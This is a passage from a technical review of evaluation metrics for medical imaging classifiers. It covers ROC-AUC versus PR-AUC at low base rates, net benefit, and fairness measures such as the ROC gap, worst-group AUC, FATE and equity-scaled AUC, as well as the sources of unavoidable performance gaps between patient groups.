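A more substantial disagreement is about screening. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, chooses models by AP, partly because AP is sensitive to the top of the ranked list, "where a screening tool operates". McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC for early screening, arguing that missed cases are harmful and the threshold will therefore be low. At a low threshold, the order of two images near the top makes no difference because the tool flags both.

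The two positions assume different uses of the scores. If specialists have time to examine only the highest-scoring patients, the order at the top of the ranking determines who they see. If the tool must find nearly every case, the pairs of patients it most needs to order correctly are much further down. The rarity of the disease does not determine which use applies.

In 2023, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticized the use of ROC-AUC in predictive analytics. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replied that some of their concerns would apply to any metric.

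### When PR-AUC suits the task

McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC where false positives are much worse than missed cases and there are no groups to treat fairly. Their example is choosing molecules for drug development from a large library. Only the most promising molecules go on to expensive experiments, so a ranking mistake matters mostly near the top of the list, where it wastes money. Searching an image archive for a few good examples of an object is a similar task.

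They prefer ROC-AUC in three other situations: when nobody knows yet how the model will be used, when missed cases are very harmful, and when a scarce resource has to be shared fairly between groups. In the second, ROC-AUC is better than the precision-recall area but still imperfect, because it weights all mistakes equally even though those at low scores matter most. In the third, the important mistakes are those near the top of each group's own ranking, and no single area computed over everyone isolates them.

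Which model has the highest PR-AUC can depend on the software used to calculate it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* compared ten tools that researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies and found that the tools ranked classifiers differently.

### Two winners in an endoscopy challenge

The share of positives in the test set can also decide which model is chosen. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the RARE25 challenge. Eleven teams built classifiers to find neoplasia (early cancer or precancerous growth) in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. The test set had 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, a base rate of 12%. Because neoplasia is much rarer in routine check-ups,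 the organizers also drew 1,000 samples with 100 negatives for every positive.

On the full test set, the team IMSY had the highest PR-AUC, at 0.822. In samples with 100 negatives per positive, the team UT had the highest median PR-AUC, at 0.532. UT came first on PR-AUC in 58% of these samples and a third team, MEDAI, in 40%, so IMSY almost never did. But IMSY came first on ROC-AUC in 60% of the same samples. The models had not changed, and every sample contained the same negatives. A lower base rate can reverse the order of two models whose curves cross, as with group C in the worked example.

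Jaspers and colleagues cite McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area is always preferable, and that the choice depends on how doctors will use the model. They ranked the teams mainly by precision at the threshold that finds 90% of the neoplasia images, rather than by either area. IMSY won with 32.0% on the full test set, but its precision was only 3.5% at the realistic ratio of 100 images without neoplasia to each image with it, where no team reached 4%. By the precision formula, both of IMSY's figures imply that the model would flag about a quarter of the images without neoplasia. At 100 to 1, this means roughly 28 false alarms for each true finding, which would be hard to guess from IMSY's ROC-AUC of 0.920.

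### Guidance for clinical prediction

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, go further than McDermott and colleagues and advise against PR-AUC for medical models in general. They assessed 32 measures and see no grounds for calling ROC-AUC misleading when a disease is rare. ROC-AUC is meant to measure how well a model separates people with the disease from people without it, and how rare a disease is is separate from how serious an error is. PR-AUC ignores true negatives, which in medicine are people spared an unnecessary treatment, so using it implies a judgement about how serious different errors are without anyone having stated that judgement.

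Matos and colleagues gave a similar reason for their judgment on comparing PR-AUC between groups, but Van Calster is an author of both papers, so the two opinions are not independent.

Van Calster and colleagues do not consider ROC-AUC sufficient either, and say that no value of it is high enough to show that a model is useful. They consider it essential to report ROC-AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. The version published in a medical journal, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same list.

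Net benefit makes the costs explicit. For N patients and a threshold t on the predicted probability, it is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Van Calster and colleagues apply net benefit to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Among 894 women, the model had 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.44. Performing the extensive operation on all the women would give 0.43, so the model is only slightly better at this threshold, although its ROC-AUC is 0.91.

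For the same reason, Van Calster and colleagues object to requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which RARE25 used to set its threshold. Under such a rule, the number of false alarms per case found can vary widely with the base rate and the model. They would first decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold accordingly. For Barrett's oesophagus, that means deciding whether finding one early cancer is worth 28 needless second looks.

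Net benefit suits choosing one model for one population. It is hard to use for comparing groups because its maximum is the base rate, so a group with more disease can score higher even if the model's error rates are equal across groups. Dividing by the base rate sets every group's maximum at 1, but the penalty for false positives still depends on how common the disease is in each group.

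## MEDFAIR and later benchmarks that rank methods by ROC gap

Researchers often judge training methods meant to reduce bias by whether they shrink the ROC gap. *MEDFAIR* (Zong and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of such methods for medical images, also reports the worst-group AUC, because the gap can shrink without performance improving for any group. It compared ten methods with ordinary training, and none did significantly better on either measure.

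### Ten datasets and ten alternatives to ordinary training

Earlier studies used different datasets, networks and fairness measures, so their results were hard to compare. Zong and colleagues ran every method on the same ten datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Type | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 | Chest X-ray | Age, sex, race |
| CheXpert | 222,793 | Chest X-ray | Age, sex, race |
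| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,012 | Skin | Skin type |
| HAM10000 | 9,948 | Skin | Age, sex |
| OL3I | 8,139 | Heart CT | Age, sex |
| ADNI 1.5T | 550 | Brain MRI | Age, sex |
| PAPILA | 420 | Retinal photograph | Age, sex |
| OCT | 384 | Retinal scan | Age |
| COVID-CT-MD | 308 | Lung CT | Age, sex |
| ADNI 3T | 110 | Brain MRI | Age, sex |

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images and ignores groups. The ten alternatives fall into five families:

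- Resampling shows the network images from small groups more often, so that every group appears equally often.
- One method trains a separate classifier for each group on top of shared image features.
- Three adversarial methods (LAFTR, CFair and LNL) discourage features that reveal a patient's group.
- Two disentanglement methods (EnD and ODR) try to separate information about the group from information about the disease.
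- Three methods come from research on making models robust to new data. GroupDRO minimizes the error of the worst-off group during training. SAM and SWAD look for solutions that small changes to the network barely affect, and do not use group labels.

Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models for the benchmark, all based on ResNet-18, a fairly small network. For each dataset and characteristic, they calculated overall ROC-AUC, worst-group AUC and the ROC gap.

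If a classifier's scores do not depend on a patient's group once the true label is known, every group has the same ROC area. This condition is stricter than a zero ROC gap, because scores can give equal areas without meeting it.

### Choosing which version of a model to keep

Developers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep one. Studies of bias reduction had used different rules for this choice, or had not stated their rule, so Zong and colleagues tested three rules. In a made-up example where the rules disagree, most of the validation images come from group A.

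| Version | ROC-AUC, A | ROC-AUC, B | Overall ROC-AUC | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Best overall performance |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | Minimax Pareto |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Distance to optimal |

The minimax Pareto rule first discards any version if another has a higher AUC for one group and at least as high an AUC for the other. It then selects the remaining version with the highest worst-group AUC. The distance-to-optimal rule takes the highest AUC that any version achieves for each group, here 0.92 and 0.83, and selects the version whose two AUCs are closest to that pair.

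With ordinary training, the minimax Pareto rule ranked about 1.5 out of 3 on average for worst-group AUC, compared with about 2.5 for the overall rule. This difference was statistically significant, and the minimax Pareto rule did not significantly lower overall ROC-AUC. Developers can apply the rule without changing how they train a model, but they need group labels for the validation images.

### No significant improvement on ordinary training

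Zong and colleagues then compared the eleven training methods, using the minimax Pareto rule for all of them. They ranked the methods separately for each dataset and characteristic and averaged the ranks. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would explain, and then a Nemenyi test to compare the methods in pairs.

In MEDFAIR, no method significantly beat ordinary training on worst-group AUC, overall AUC or the ROC gap. The same was true on images from a different source, such as when models trained on CheXpert were tested on MIMIC-CXR. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on images from the original source fell below it on the new ones. SWAD ranked first on worst-group and overall AUC in both settings, but its lead over ordinary training was not significant.

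This is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem, because the test can detect only large differences. With the 20 pairings of dataset and characteristic in the table of datasets, the standard formula for the Nemenyi test at the 5% level requires two of the eleven methods to differ by about 3.4 places in average rank. For the three selection rules, the threshold is only about 0.7 places, which is why a difference of one place was enough there. The 20 rankings are also not independent, since those for age, sex and race in CheXpert use the same images. Ranking also discards the size of a difference and gives the 110 scans in ADNI 3T as much weight as the 370,955 images in MIMIC-CXR.

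Even so, a method that reliably helped by a large amount would probably have been detected. Zong and colleagues suggest that most methods address a single cause of bias, such as the small size of some groups, whereas real datasets combine several.

*FairTune* gives another explanation. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so every group has a ROC-AUC near 1 during training and the gap appears only on new images. A fairness penalty calculated on the training images therefore has almost nothing to correct. *FairTune* illustrates this with PAPILA, then uses validation images to decide which of 36 parts of a pre-trained network to retrain, usually to maximize performance on the worst-performing group. It reports fairer results than ordinary fine-tuning on a range of medical datasets.

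### Levelling down

Suppose a classifier has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, and a new training method lowers group A's to 0.80. The ROC gap falls from 0.10 to 0 and the ROC ratio rises from 0.89 to 1, but the classifier is worse for group A and no better for group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Zong and colleagues cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that large image networks typically reach equal performance this way, and that in practice both groups often end up worse off.

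The worst-group AUC is 0.80 before and after the change, which correctly shows no progress. But it does not show the harm to group A, so the two classifiers would rank as equally good. The second classifier fails the minimax Pareto rule because the first is better for A and no worse for B. Reporting overall ROC-AUC, or both groups' AUCs, would also show the loss.

Zong and colleagues recommend worst-group AUC for diagnosis, where helping one patient need not harm another. They consider the gap more relevant when groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds. That second recommendation is doubtful, because who gets a bed depends partly on how patients in group A rank against patients in group B, which the ROC gap does not measure. Narrowing the gap by ranking group A's patients less accurately does not in itself give beds to the sickest patients in group B.

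Worst-group AUC shares some weaknesses with the gap. It can be low because a small group's AUC is low by chance, or because the task is harder in one group.

### Synthetic X-rays: a wider gap although every group improved

The opposite of levelling down also occurs. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator that produces chest X-rays from a written description, including the patient's age, sex and race. They took the radiology reports in their MIMIC training set and requested an image for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. After automatic checks, they had 565,154 synthetic images, including 97,903 of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 among the real training images.

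Moroianu and colleagues trained one classifier on 66,760 real images, starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs. They trained another on the synthetic images first and then on the same real images. For each of eight combined groups, they averaged ROC-AUC over eight labels, then took the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Because of the averaging, differences between groups that run in opposite directions on two labels can cancel out.

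| Test images | Groups | Overall ROC-AUC, real only | Overall ROC-AUC, synthetic first | ROC gap, real only | ROC gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Sex and race | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| MIMIC | Sex and age | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
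| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.721 | 0.781 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the second classifier was better for all eight groups, but the gap between the highest and lowest areas under the ROC curve widened by 0.02. A benchmark that ranked the two by ROC gap would place the first classifier higher, although it is worse for every group. Moroianu and colleagues also compared how often the classifiers wrongly labelled sick patients' X-rays "no finding". On this measure, the gap between the best and worst groups on PadChest narrowed from 0.603 to 0.490.

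Moroianu and colleagues report that the ROC gap fell by an average of 16% across the four comparisons on images from other hospitals. Including the two comparisons on MIMIC gives about 12%. In all six comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap. Because both classifiers scored the same images, the intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference between the gaps. The paper doesn't test that difference for significance, since its tests compare only the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves.

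Small groups are one reason for the uncertainty. If the 7,584 images in the MIMIC test set have the same racial mix as the training set, only about 280 show Asian patients, and the study divides them again by sex. Far fewer would have any particular disease. Asian women were also the only one of the eight MIMIC sex-race groups for which the second classifier was not significantly better.

### A limit on the loss of overall performance

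To guard against levelling down, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* accepts a bias-reduction method only if the ROC gap falls and overall ROC-AUC drops by no more than 0.02. It audits ordinary classifiers and simulated quantum ones, comparing three skin-type groups on skin images and three age groups on chest X-rays.

The table shows four of its results. Gradient reversal is an adversarial method that trains a network to hide a patient's group. The equalized-odds penalty discourages differences between groups in the average score for images with the same true label.

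| Classifier and images | Method | Overall ROC-AUC | ROC gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum neural network, skin | Gradient reversal | 0.737 to 0.695 | 0.159 to 0.011 | Rejected |
| Support vector machine, skin | Gradient reversal | 0.771 to 0.755 | 0.096 to 0.020 | Accepted |
| Quantum support vector machine, skin | Gradient reversal and equalized-odds penalty | 0.793 to 0.808 | 0.229 to 0.083 | Accepted |
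| Quantum neural network, X-rays | Gradient reversal | 0.790 to 0.820 | 0.260 to 0.287 | Rejected |

The rule catches the first case, which has the smallest gap of any configuration tested on skin images. The second case passes, although it also looks like levelling down. Before the change, the support vector machine had areas of 0.847 for the lightest skin types, 0.751 for the middle ones and 0.753 for the darkest. The audit does not report group areas after the change. If all three ended up close to the new overall area of 0.755, the area fell by about 0.09 for the lightest skin types and barely rose for the others. The audit proposes a limit on each group's loss for future work, which would catch this case.

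Because the rule requires the gap to fall, it can also reject real improvements, such as the PadChest classifier that improved for all eight groups.

The limit of 0.02 is also smaller than the standard deviations the audit reports, which are about 0.03 for X-rays and 0.05 for skin images, although the audit describes the limit as no smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Even the drop of 0.042 in the first row is within the range of those standard deviations, so a few more runs could change some verdicts.

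A model can narrow the gap without levelling down. On the X-rays, the ordinary support vector machine had areas under the ROC curve of 0.531 for patients up to 40, 0.840 for those aged 41 to 60 and 0.791 for older patients. EVA-X, a much stronger model built for chest X-rays, had 0.945, 0.934 and 0.907. The gap fell from 0.309 to 0.038 because EVA-X did better in every group, most of all in the youngest.

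### A score that rewards relative changes

Some researchers combine performance and fairness in one number, so that a benchmark can produce a single ranking. Gao and colleagues use a score called FATE, from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. If ordinary training gives an overall ROC-AUC of A₀ and a ROC gap of G₀, and a new method gives A and G, then

FATE = (A − A₀)/A₀ − (G − G₀)/G₀.

The score is the percentage gain in overall ROC-AUC plus the percentage reduction in the gap, both written as decimals. Ordinary training scores 0. (The formula in the paper has an equalized-odds gap in place of G, but the published results fit this version.)

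Gao and colleagues trained models to detect effusion on CheXpert and also tested them on MIMIC. Their CheXpert data included 92,981 images of men and 48,009 of women, 82,192 of White patients and 58,798 of others, and 87,191 of patients aged 60 or over and 53,799 of younger ones.

| Method, effusion on MIMIC | Overall ROC-AUC | ROC gap | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairREAD | 0.911 | 0.085 | 0.401 |
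| FairAdaBN | 0.846 | 0.085 | 0.329 |
| LNTL | 0.899 | 0.115 | 0.173 |
| FCRO | 0.905 | 0.127 | 0.094 |
| Ordinary training | 0.904 | 0.140 | 0 |
| AL | 0.910 | 0.142 | −0.008 |

FairREAD deserves first place because it has the highest overall ROC-AUC and ties for the smallest gap. But FairAdaBN comes second despite losing 0.058 in overall ROC-AUC. A classifier that gave every X-ray the same score would have an ROC-AUC of 0.5 in every group and therefore no gap. Its FATE would be 0.55, better than that of any method in the table.

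This happens because FATE divides the change in the gap by G₀. Gaps are much smaller than areas, so the same absolute change is a far larger percentage of the gap. In the CheXpert test for effusion, ordinary training gives an overall ROC-AUC of 0.888 and a gap of 0.047, so reducing the gap by 0.01 raises FATE as much as increasing the ROC-AUC by 0.19. For fractures, where the original gap is 0.164, the same reduction counts as much as an increase of 0.05. A given reduction therefore raises FATE more when the original gap is smaller, even though it matters no more to patients.

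### Equity-scaled AUC

Equity-scaled AUC divides the overall area by a penalty for differences between groups:

equity-scaled AUC = overall ROC-AUC / (1 + sum of |overall ROC-AUC − group ROC-AUC|).

This avoids the extreme weights in FATE, and a classifier that gives every image the same score gets only 0.50. The measure still rewards levelling down. The table compares four versions of a classifier for two groups, taking the overall area as the average of the two groups' areas.

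| Version | Group areas | ROC gap | Worst-group AUC | FATE | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Levelled down | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Worse for both | 0.78, 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Better for both | 0.96, 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.83 | −0.25 | 0.79 |

Both combined scores rank the levelled-down version first, and both rank a version that is worse for both groups above the original. FATE ranks the version that is better for both groups last. Of the four measures, only worst-group AUC ranks it first.

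The preference for levelling down does not depend on these particular numbers. Write m for the overall area and d for the gap, so the groups have areas of m + d/2 and m − d/2. Lowering the better group to the level of the weaker one changes equity-scaled AUC by

d (m − d/2 − 0.5) / (1 + d).

This is positive whenever the weaker group's area, m − d/2, is above 0.5. So with two groups, levelling down raises the score of any classifier that does better than chance for both.

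The penalty also grows with the number of groups, because it is a sum. If a study divided the same patients into eight groups, four with areas of 0.90 and four with 0.80, the original version would give a score of 0.61 instead of 0.77. Scores from studies with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable. Using the average deviation would remove this problem, but the score would still reward levelling down.

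### Near-chance models with high fairness scores

*FOCUS*, the retinal benchmark, combines the ROC gap with gaps in accuracy and equalized odds into a fairness score, where higher values mean smaller gaps. Only three of its ten datasets include the age and sex information needed for the score. *FOCUS* splits patients at the median age, which avoids very small groups of young patients. A group can still have as few as 10 images, though, so chance can strongly affect its ROC-AUC.

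*FOCUS* tests general-purpose models such as CLIP in two ways. With a simple classifier trained on their image features, the models have an average ROC-AUC of 0.829 and a fairness score of 0.923. When they match images to written descriptions without further training, ROC-AUC falls to 0.549, close to chance, but the fairness score rises to 0.934. Two versions of RETFound, a model built for retinal images, have a ROC-AUC of 0.50 on all ten datasets. A model that performs at chance in every group has almost no ROC gap, apart from sampling noise.

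Small changes in the test can also reverse a fairness ranking. *FOCUS* asked several language models that accept images whether an eye showed disease. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had an average fairness gap of 0.039, compared with 0.050 for the general model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. With an added instruction to act as an expert ophthalmologist, the gap rose to 0.049 for MedGemma-27B and fell to 0.041 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, so LLaVA-NeXT-8B looked fairer. With that instruction, LLaVA-NeXT-8B's ROC-AUC was only 0.573, compared with 0.769 for MedGemma-27B.

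## When the best possible classifier still has unequal ROC areas

Even the best classifier that anyone could build from the available data generally performs better for some groups than for others, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Their result calls into question the practice of ranking training methods by their ROC gap, which assumes that a good enough classifier could have a gap near 0.

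Randomly rebalancing one group's positives and negatives leaves its expected ROC-AUC unchanged. This is consistent with the common view, reflected in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, that ROC-AUC does not depend on the base rate. But two groups with different base rates can still have unequal ROC areas, depending on how else their images differ.

### Label shift

Under label shift, a condition is more common in one group than in another, but images with the condition have the same distribution in each group, and so do images without it. Formally, P(Y | A) varies between groups while P(X | Y, A) does not, where X is the image, Y is the label and A is the group.

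Suppose a classifier takes only the image as input, not the group. Positives then have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do negatives. TPR and FPR are therefore equal across groups at every threshold, so the ROC curves coincide and the ROC gap is 0. This is true even of a badly trained classifier. The three-level classifier in the worked example behaves this way.

If the classifier also takes the group as input, it can raise the scores of the group with the higher base rate, so TPR and FPR at a shared threshold may differ between groups. The best possible classifier would still have equal ROC curves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image has the label are the group's overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the image. Using the group therefore raises or lowers all of that group's scores without changing their order.

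Label shift is plausible when a disease causes what the image shows in the same way for everyone. This assumption often fails in medical testing. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence.

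Nearly equal ROC areas do not prove label shift either. In the MIMIC chest X-rays that Glocker and colleagues tested, the ROC-AUC for effusion was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients, despite their different base rates. Under label shift, the two groups would also have had equal error rates at a shared threshold, but TPR was 84% for White patients and 79% for Black patients, and FPR was 22% and 15%, respectively.

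### Covariate shift: an example with three levels of risk

Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of images, P(X | A), but the same image has the same risk, P(Y | X, A), in every group. This assumption fits labels that follow from what the image shows, such as a radiologist's reading of it or a disease that develops later.

Suppose images come in three types, with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a classifier reports each image's risk exactly. Each group has 1,000 images. In group A, half have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9. In group B, 80% have a risk of 0.1 and 20% have a risk of 0.5.

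| Risk | A: positives | A: negatives | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 180 | 820 |

The base rate is 50% in group A and 18% in group B. Each group has only two types of image, so its ROC curve has one point between the corners, and the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. For A, TPR is 450/500 and FPR is 50/500, which gives an ROC-AUC of 0.90. For B, TPR is 100/180 and FPR is 100/820, which gives 0.72. The ROC gap is 0.18.

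No classifier that uses these images could do better for B. Ranking images by their true risk gives the highest possible ROC-AUC, and nothing in the images separates positives from negatives within a type. The only way to close the gap is to rank A's images less accurately, which is known as levelling down.

The gap comes from how widely the risks are spread, not from the base rates. A group with half its images at a risk of 0.3 and half at 0.7 has the same base rate as A, but its best possible ROC-AUC is only 0.70. Base rates can also differ under covariate shift with hardly any gap in ROC-AUC. Pfohl and colleagues simulated two groups with the same spread of a single variable but different averages. A calculation from their settings gives base rates of about 28% and 50%, but a best possible ROC-AUC of about 0.63 in both groups.

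Researchers who test clinical risk scores call this a case-mix effect, after the mix of patients in a study. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that ROC-AUC tends to be lower when the people in a dataset are more alike. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* gives an example from heart disease. Across several studies, each five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages raised a model's ROC-AUC by about 0.05.

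### Presentation shift

Under presentation shift, the base rates are equal across groups (P(Y | A) is constant), but the condition, or its absence, looks different in different groups (P(X | Y, A) varies). This difference in appearance alone can make the ROC areas differ.

In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation of presentation shift, half of each group has the condition. In the first group, positives average 1 on the single variable and negatives average −1. In the second, positives average 0 and negatives average 1. All the distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible ROC-AUC is therefore 0.92 in the first group and 0.76 in the second, a gap of 0.16. A classifier can reach both ROC-AUCs only if it is told which group each case belongs to, because high values of the variable point to the condition in the first group and away from it in the second.

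Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. Pfohl and colleagues also consider outcome shift, where groups have the same mix of images but a given image carries a different risk depending on the group, and cases where both the mix and the risk differ.

### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To find out whether one of these differences accounts for a group's performance, Pfohl and colleagues compare the group with a reweighted version of the whole population. They choose a variable V, such as the image, the label or the score. Each case gets the weight

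w = P(A = a | V),

the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to group a. After weighting, V has the same distribution in the population as in the group. The test statistic is the group's performance minus the performance in the weighted population. If it is close to 0, the distribution of V is enough to account for the difference between the group and the population.

In the three-risk example, matching the population to group B on the type of image gives a weight of 0 to images with a risk of 0.9, a weight of 1 to those with a risk of 0.5, and a weight of 800/1,300 to those with a risk of 0.1. The weighted population then has the same mix of images as B and the same ROC-AUC of 0.72, so the statistic is 0.

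Matching on the label gives all positives one weight and all negatives another. These weights cancel in ROC-AUC, which stays at the whole population's value of 0.87. The statistic is −0.15, so the base rate alone does not account for B's lower ROC-AUC.

Which variable accounts for a difference depends on how the groups differ and on whether the classifier receives the group.

| Groups differ by | Any classifier without the group | Best possible classifier with the group |
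|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Images | Images or scores |
| Label shift | Labels | Scores |
| Presentation shift | None of the three in general | Scores |

Scores work throughout the right-hand column because the best classifier for each group is calibrated in each group. This means that knowing the group adds no information about the label once the score is known.

The weights lie between 0 and 1, so no single case can dominate the result. Reweighting the group to resemble the population would require dividing by P(A = a | V), which can be tiny. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), on which Pfohl and colleagues build, avoids extreme weights by comparing two groups only where they overlap. Pfohl and colleagues also tried this method in their simulations and got largely similar results.

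### Simulations and US census data

Pfohl and colleagues used no images in their experiments. For each simulated setting, they drew 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases, each with one numerical variable. They trained boosted decision trees with and without the group as an input.

The results generally matched the theory. For models without the group as an input, matching on the variable accounted for differences in ROC-AUC and log loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) only under covariate shift or when the variable almost revealed the group. Matching on labels accounted for the differences only under label shift, and only for models without the group. Adding the group as an input did not lower ROC-AUC, and it improved log loss in every setting except under covariate shift or when the variable almost revealed the group.

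The census experiments use records from California, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task is to predict whether a worker earns over $50,000, which is true of 20.0% of Hispanic and 50.4% of White workers in the data. The other is to predict whether a low-income person has public health insurance, with base rates ranging from 28.6% for Asian people to 50.7% for Black people.

For income, matching on the other variables, such as age, education and occupation, accounted for much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity as an input helped only slightly, so the income data look fairly close to covariate shift. For insurance, matching generally did not account for the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. A developer might improve the insurance model by giving it the group, or by finding out what the group stands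 in for. Pfohl and colleagues plot the ROC-AUC results without stating the values, so the experiments are better evidence about which variables matter than about the typical size of an unavoidable ROC gap.

### How a badly trained classifier can pass

A classifier can have a statistic of 0 and still be worse than it could be. Suppose a developer trains a classifier mostly on group A, which has no images with a risk of 0.5. The classifier never learns to recognize images with that risk and gives them the same score as images with a risk of 0.1. All of B's images then have the same score, so B's ROC-AUC is 0.50, while A's is still 0.90.

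The ROC gap is now 0.40, of which 0.22 is avoidable. But the classifier gives a given type of image the same score in both groups, so matching the population to B on image type still gives a ROC-AUC of 0.50, and the entire gap appears to come from the mix of images. Matching on scores gives 0.50 as well. Checking calibration would reveal the problem, since 10% of A's images with the shared score have the condition, compared with 18% of B's.

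Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work to separate the effects of poor training from those of unavoidable error. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same difficulty when a risk score is used on new patients. Errors in the model and a different mix of patients both change ROC-AUC, so the change alone does not show which is responsible.

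Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, suggest comparing a group's observed ROC-AUC with the value expected if every predicted risk were correct. If the two agree and the group's predicted risks are all similar because its patients are similar, refitting the model to the same inputs will not help, and researchers would need new measurements or a more varied test set. If the predicted risks vary widely but the observed ROC-AUC is far below the expected value, the model is wrong for that group and needs refitting.

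One of their simulations shows how much ROC-AUC can vary between subsets even when every case follows the same simple rule. They drew cases from two overlapping distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and the overall ROC-AUC was 0.81. Their algorithm, which looks for regions of good and poor performance, split the test cases into halves with ROC-AUCs of 0.69 and 0.88. The half with the lower ROC-AUC lay in the middle, where positives and negatives overlapped most.

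Comparing the observed and expected areas would reveal a classifier that ranks group B's images in the wrong order, but not one that gives them all the same score, because then both areas would be 0.50.

A better classifier gives more direct evidence of whether a gap is avoidable. In the chest X-ray audit described earlier, the stronger model EVA-X had a far smaller gap between age groups than the support vector machine, so most of the support vector machine's gap was avoidable. A gap that persists as developers try stronger models and add training images from the group with the lower ROC area is more likely to come from the images themselves.

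### When the image reveals the group

Applying the weighted test directly to images raises another problem. The test weights each image by the probability that it comes from the group. If another model can identify the group almost perfectly from the image, the group's images get weights near 1 and all others get weights near 0. The test then compares the group with itself, so the statistic is close to 0 however badly the classifier performs.

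*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports ROC-AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for predicting patients' groups from several kinds of medical image. At the upper end of that range, matching on the whole image would provide almost no information. Researchers could instead match on a few recorded characteristics, such as age or disease severity, but they would have to choose which ones. In *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, an earlier version of the work, Pfohl et al. (2023) warn that unsuitable variables can give misleading results.

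### Severity, equipment and testing in medical images

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) divide the causes of bias in medical image datasets into differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation. They argue that when a disease presents differently across groups, there is no reason to expect a classifier to predict it equally well in each. They also suggest that unnoticed differences in presentation may help explain why methods for reducing bias have failed in benchmarks.

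Differences in disease severity can give two groups different ROC-AUCs even if their base rates are equal. *A Novel Multimodal Implementation of a Foundation Artificial Intelligence Model* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for mild glaucoma and 0.97 for moderate-to-severe glaucoma. Suppose healthy eyes score alike in two groups, but a quarter of the first group's glaucoma cases are mild and three quarters of the second group's are. The first group would have a ROC-AUC of 0.96 and the second 0.94.

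The group with the higher ROC-AUC may have received worse care. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose doctors diagnose a disease later, when it looks more severe on chest X-rays. More severe disease is often easier to detect, which would raise the group's ROC-AUC. A classifier can also have a high ROC-AUC for a group and still be poorly calibrated for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examines a hospital mortality score that was badly calibrated for African American patients even though its ROC-AUC was higher for them than for white patients.

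Anatomy can make a disease harder to see. People of African descent tend to have a larger and deeper cup at the centre of the optic disc. According to *A vision transformer model for the detection of glaucoma*, this can hide the thinning of the rim that indicates glaucoma.

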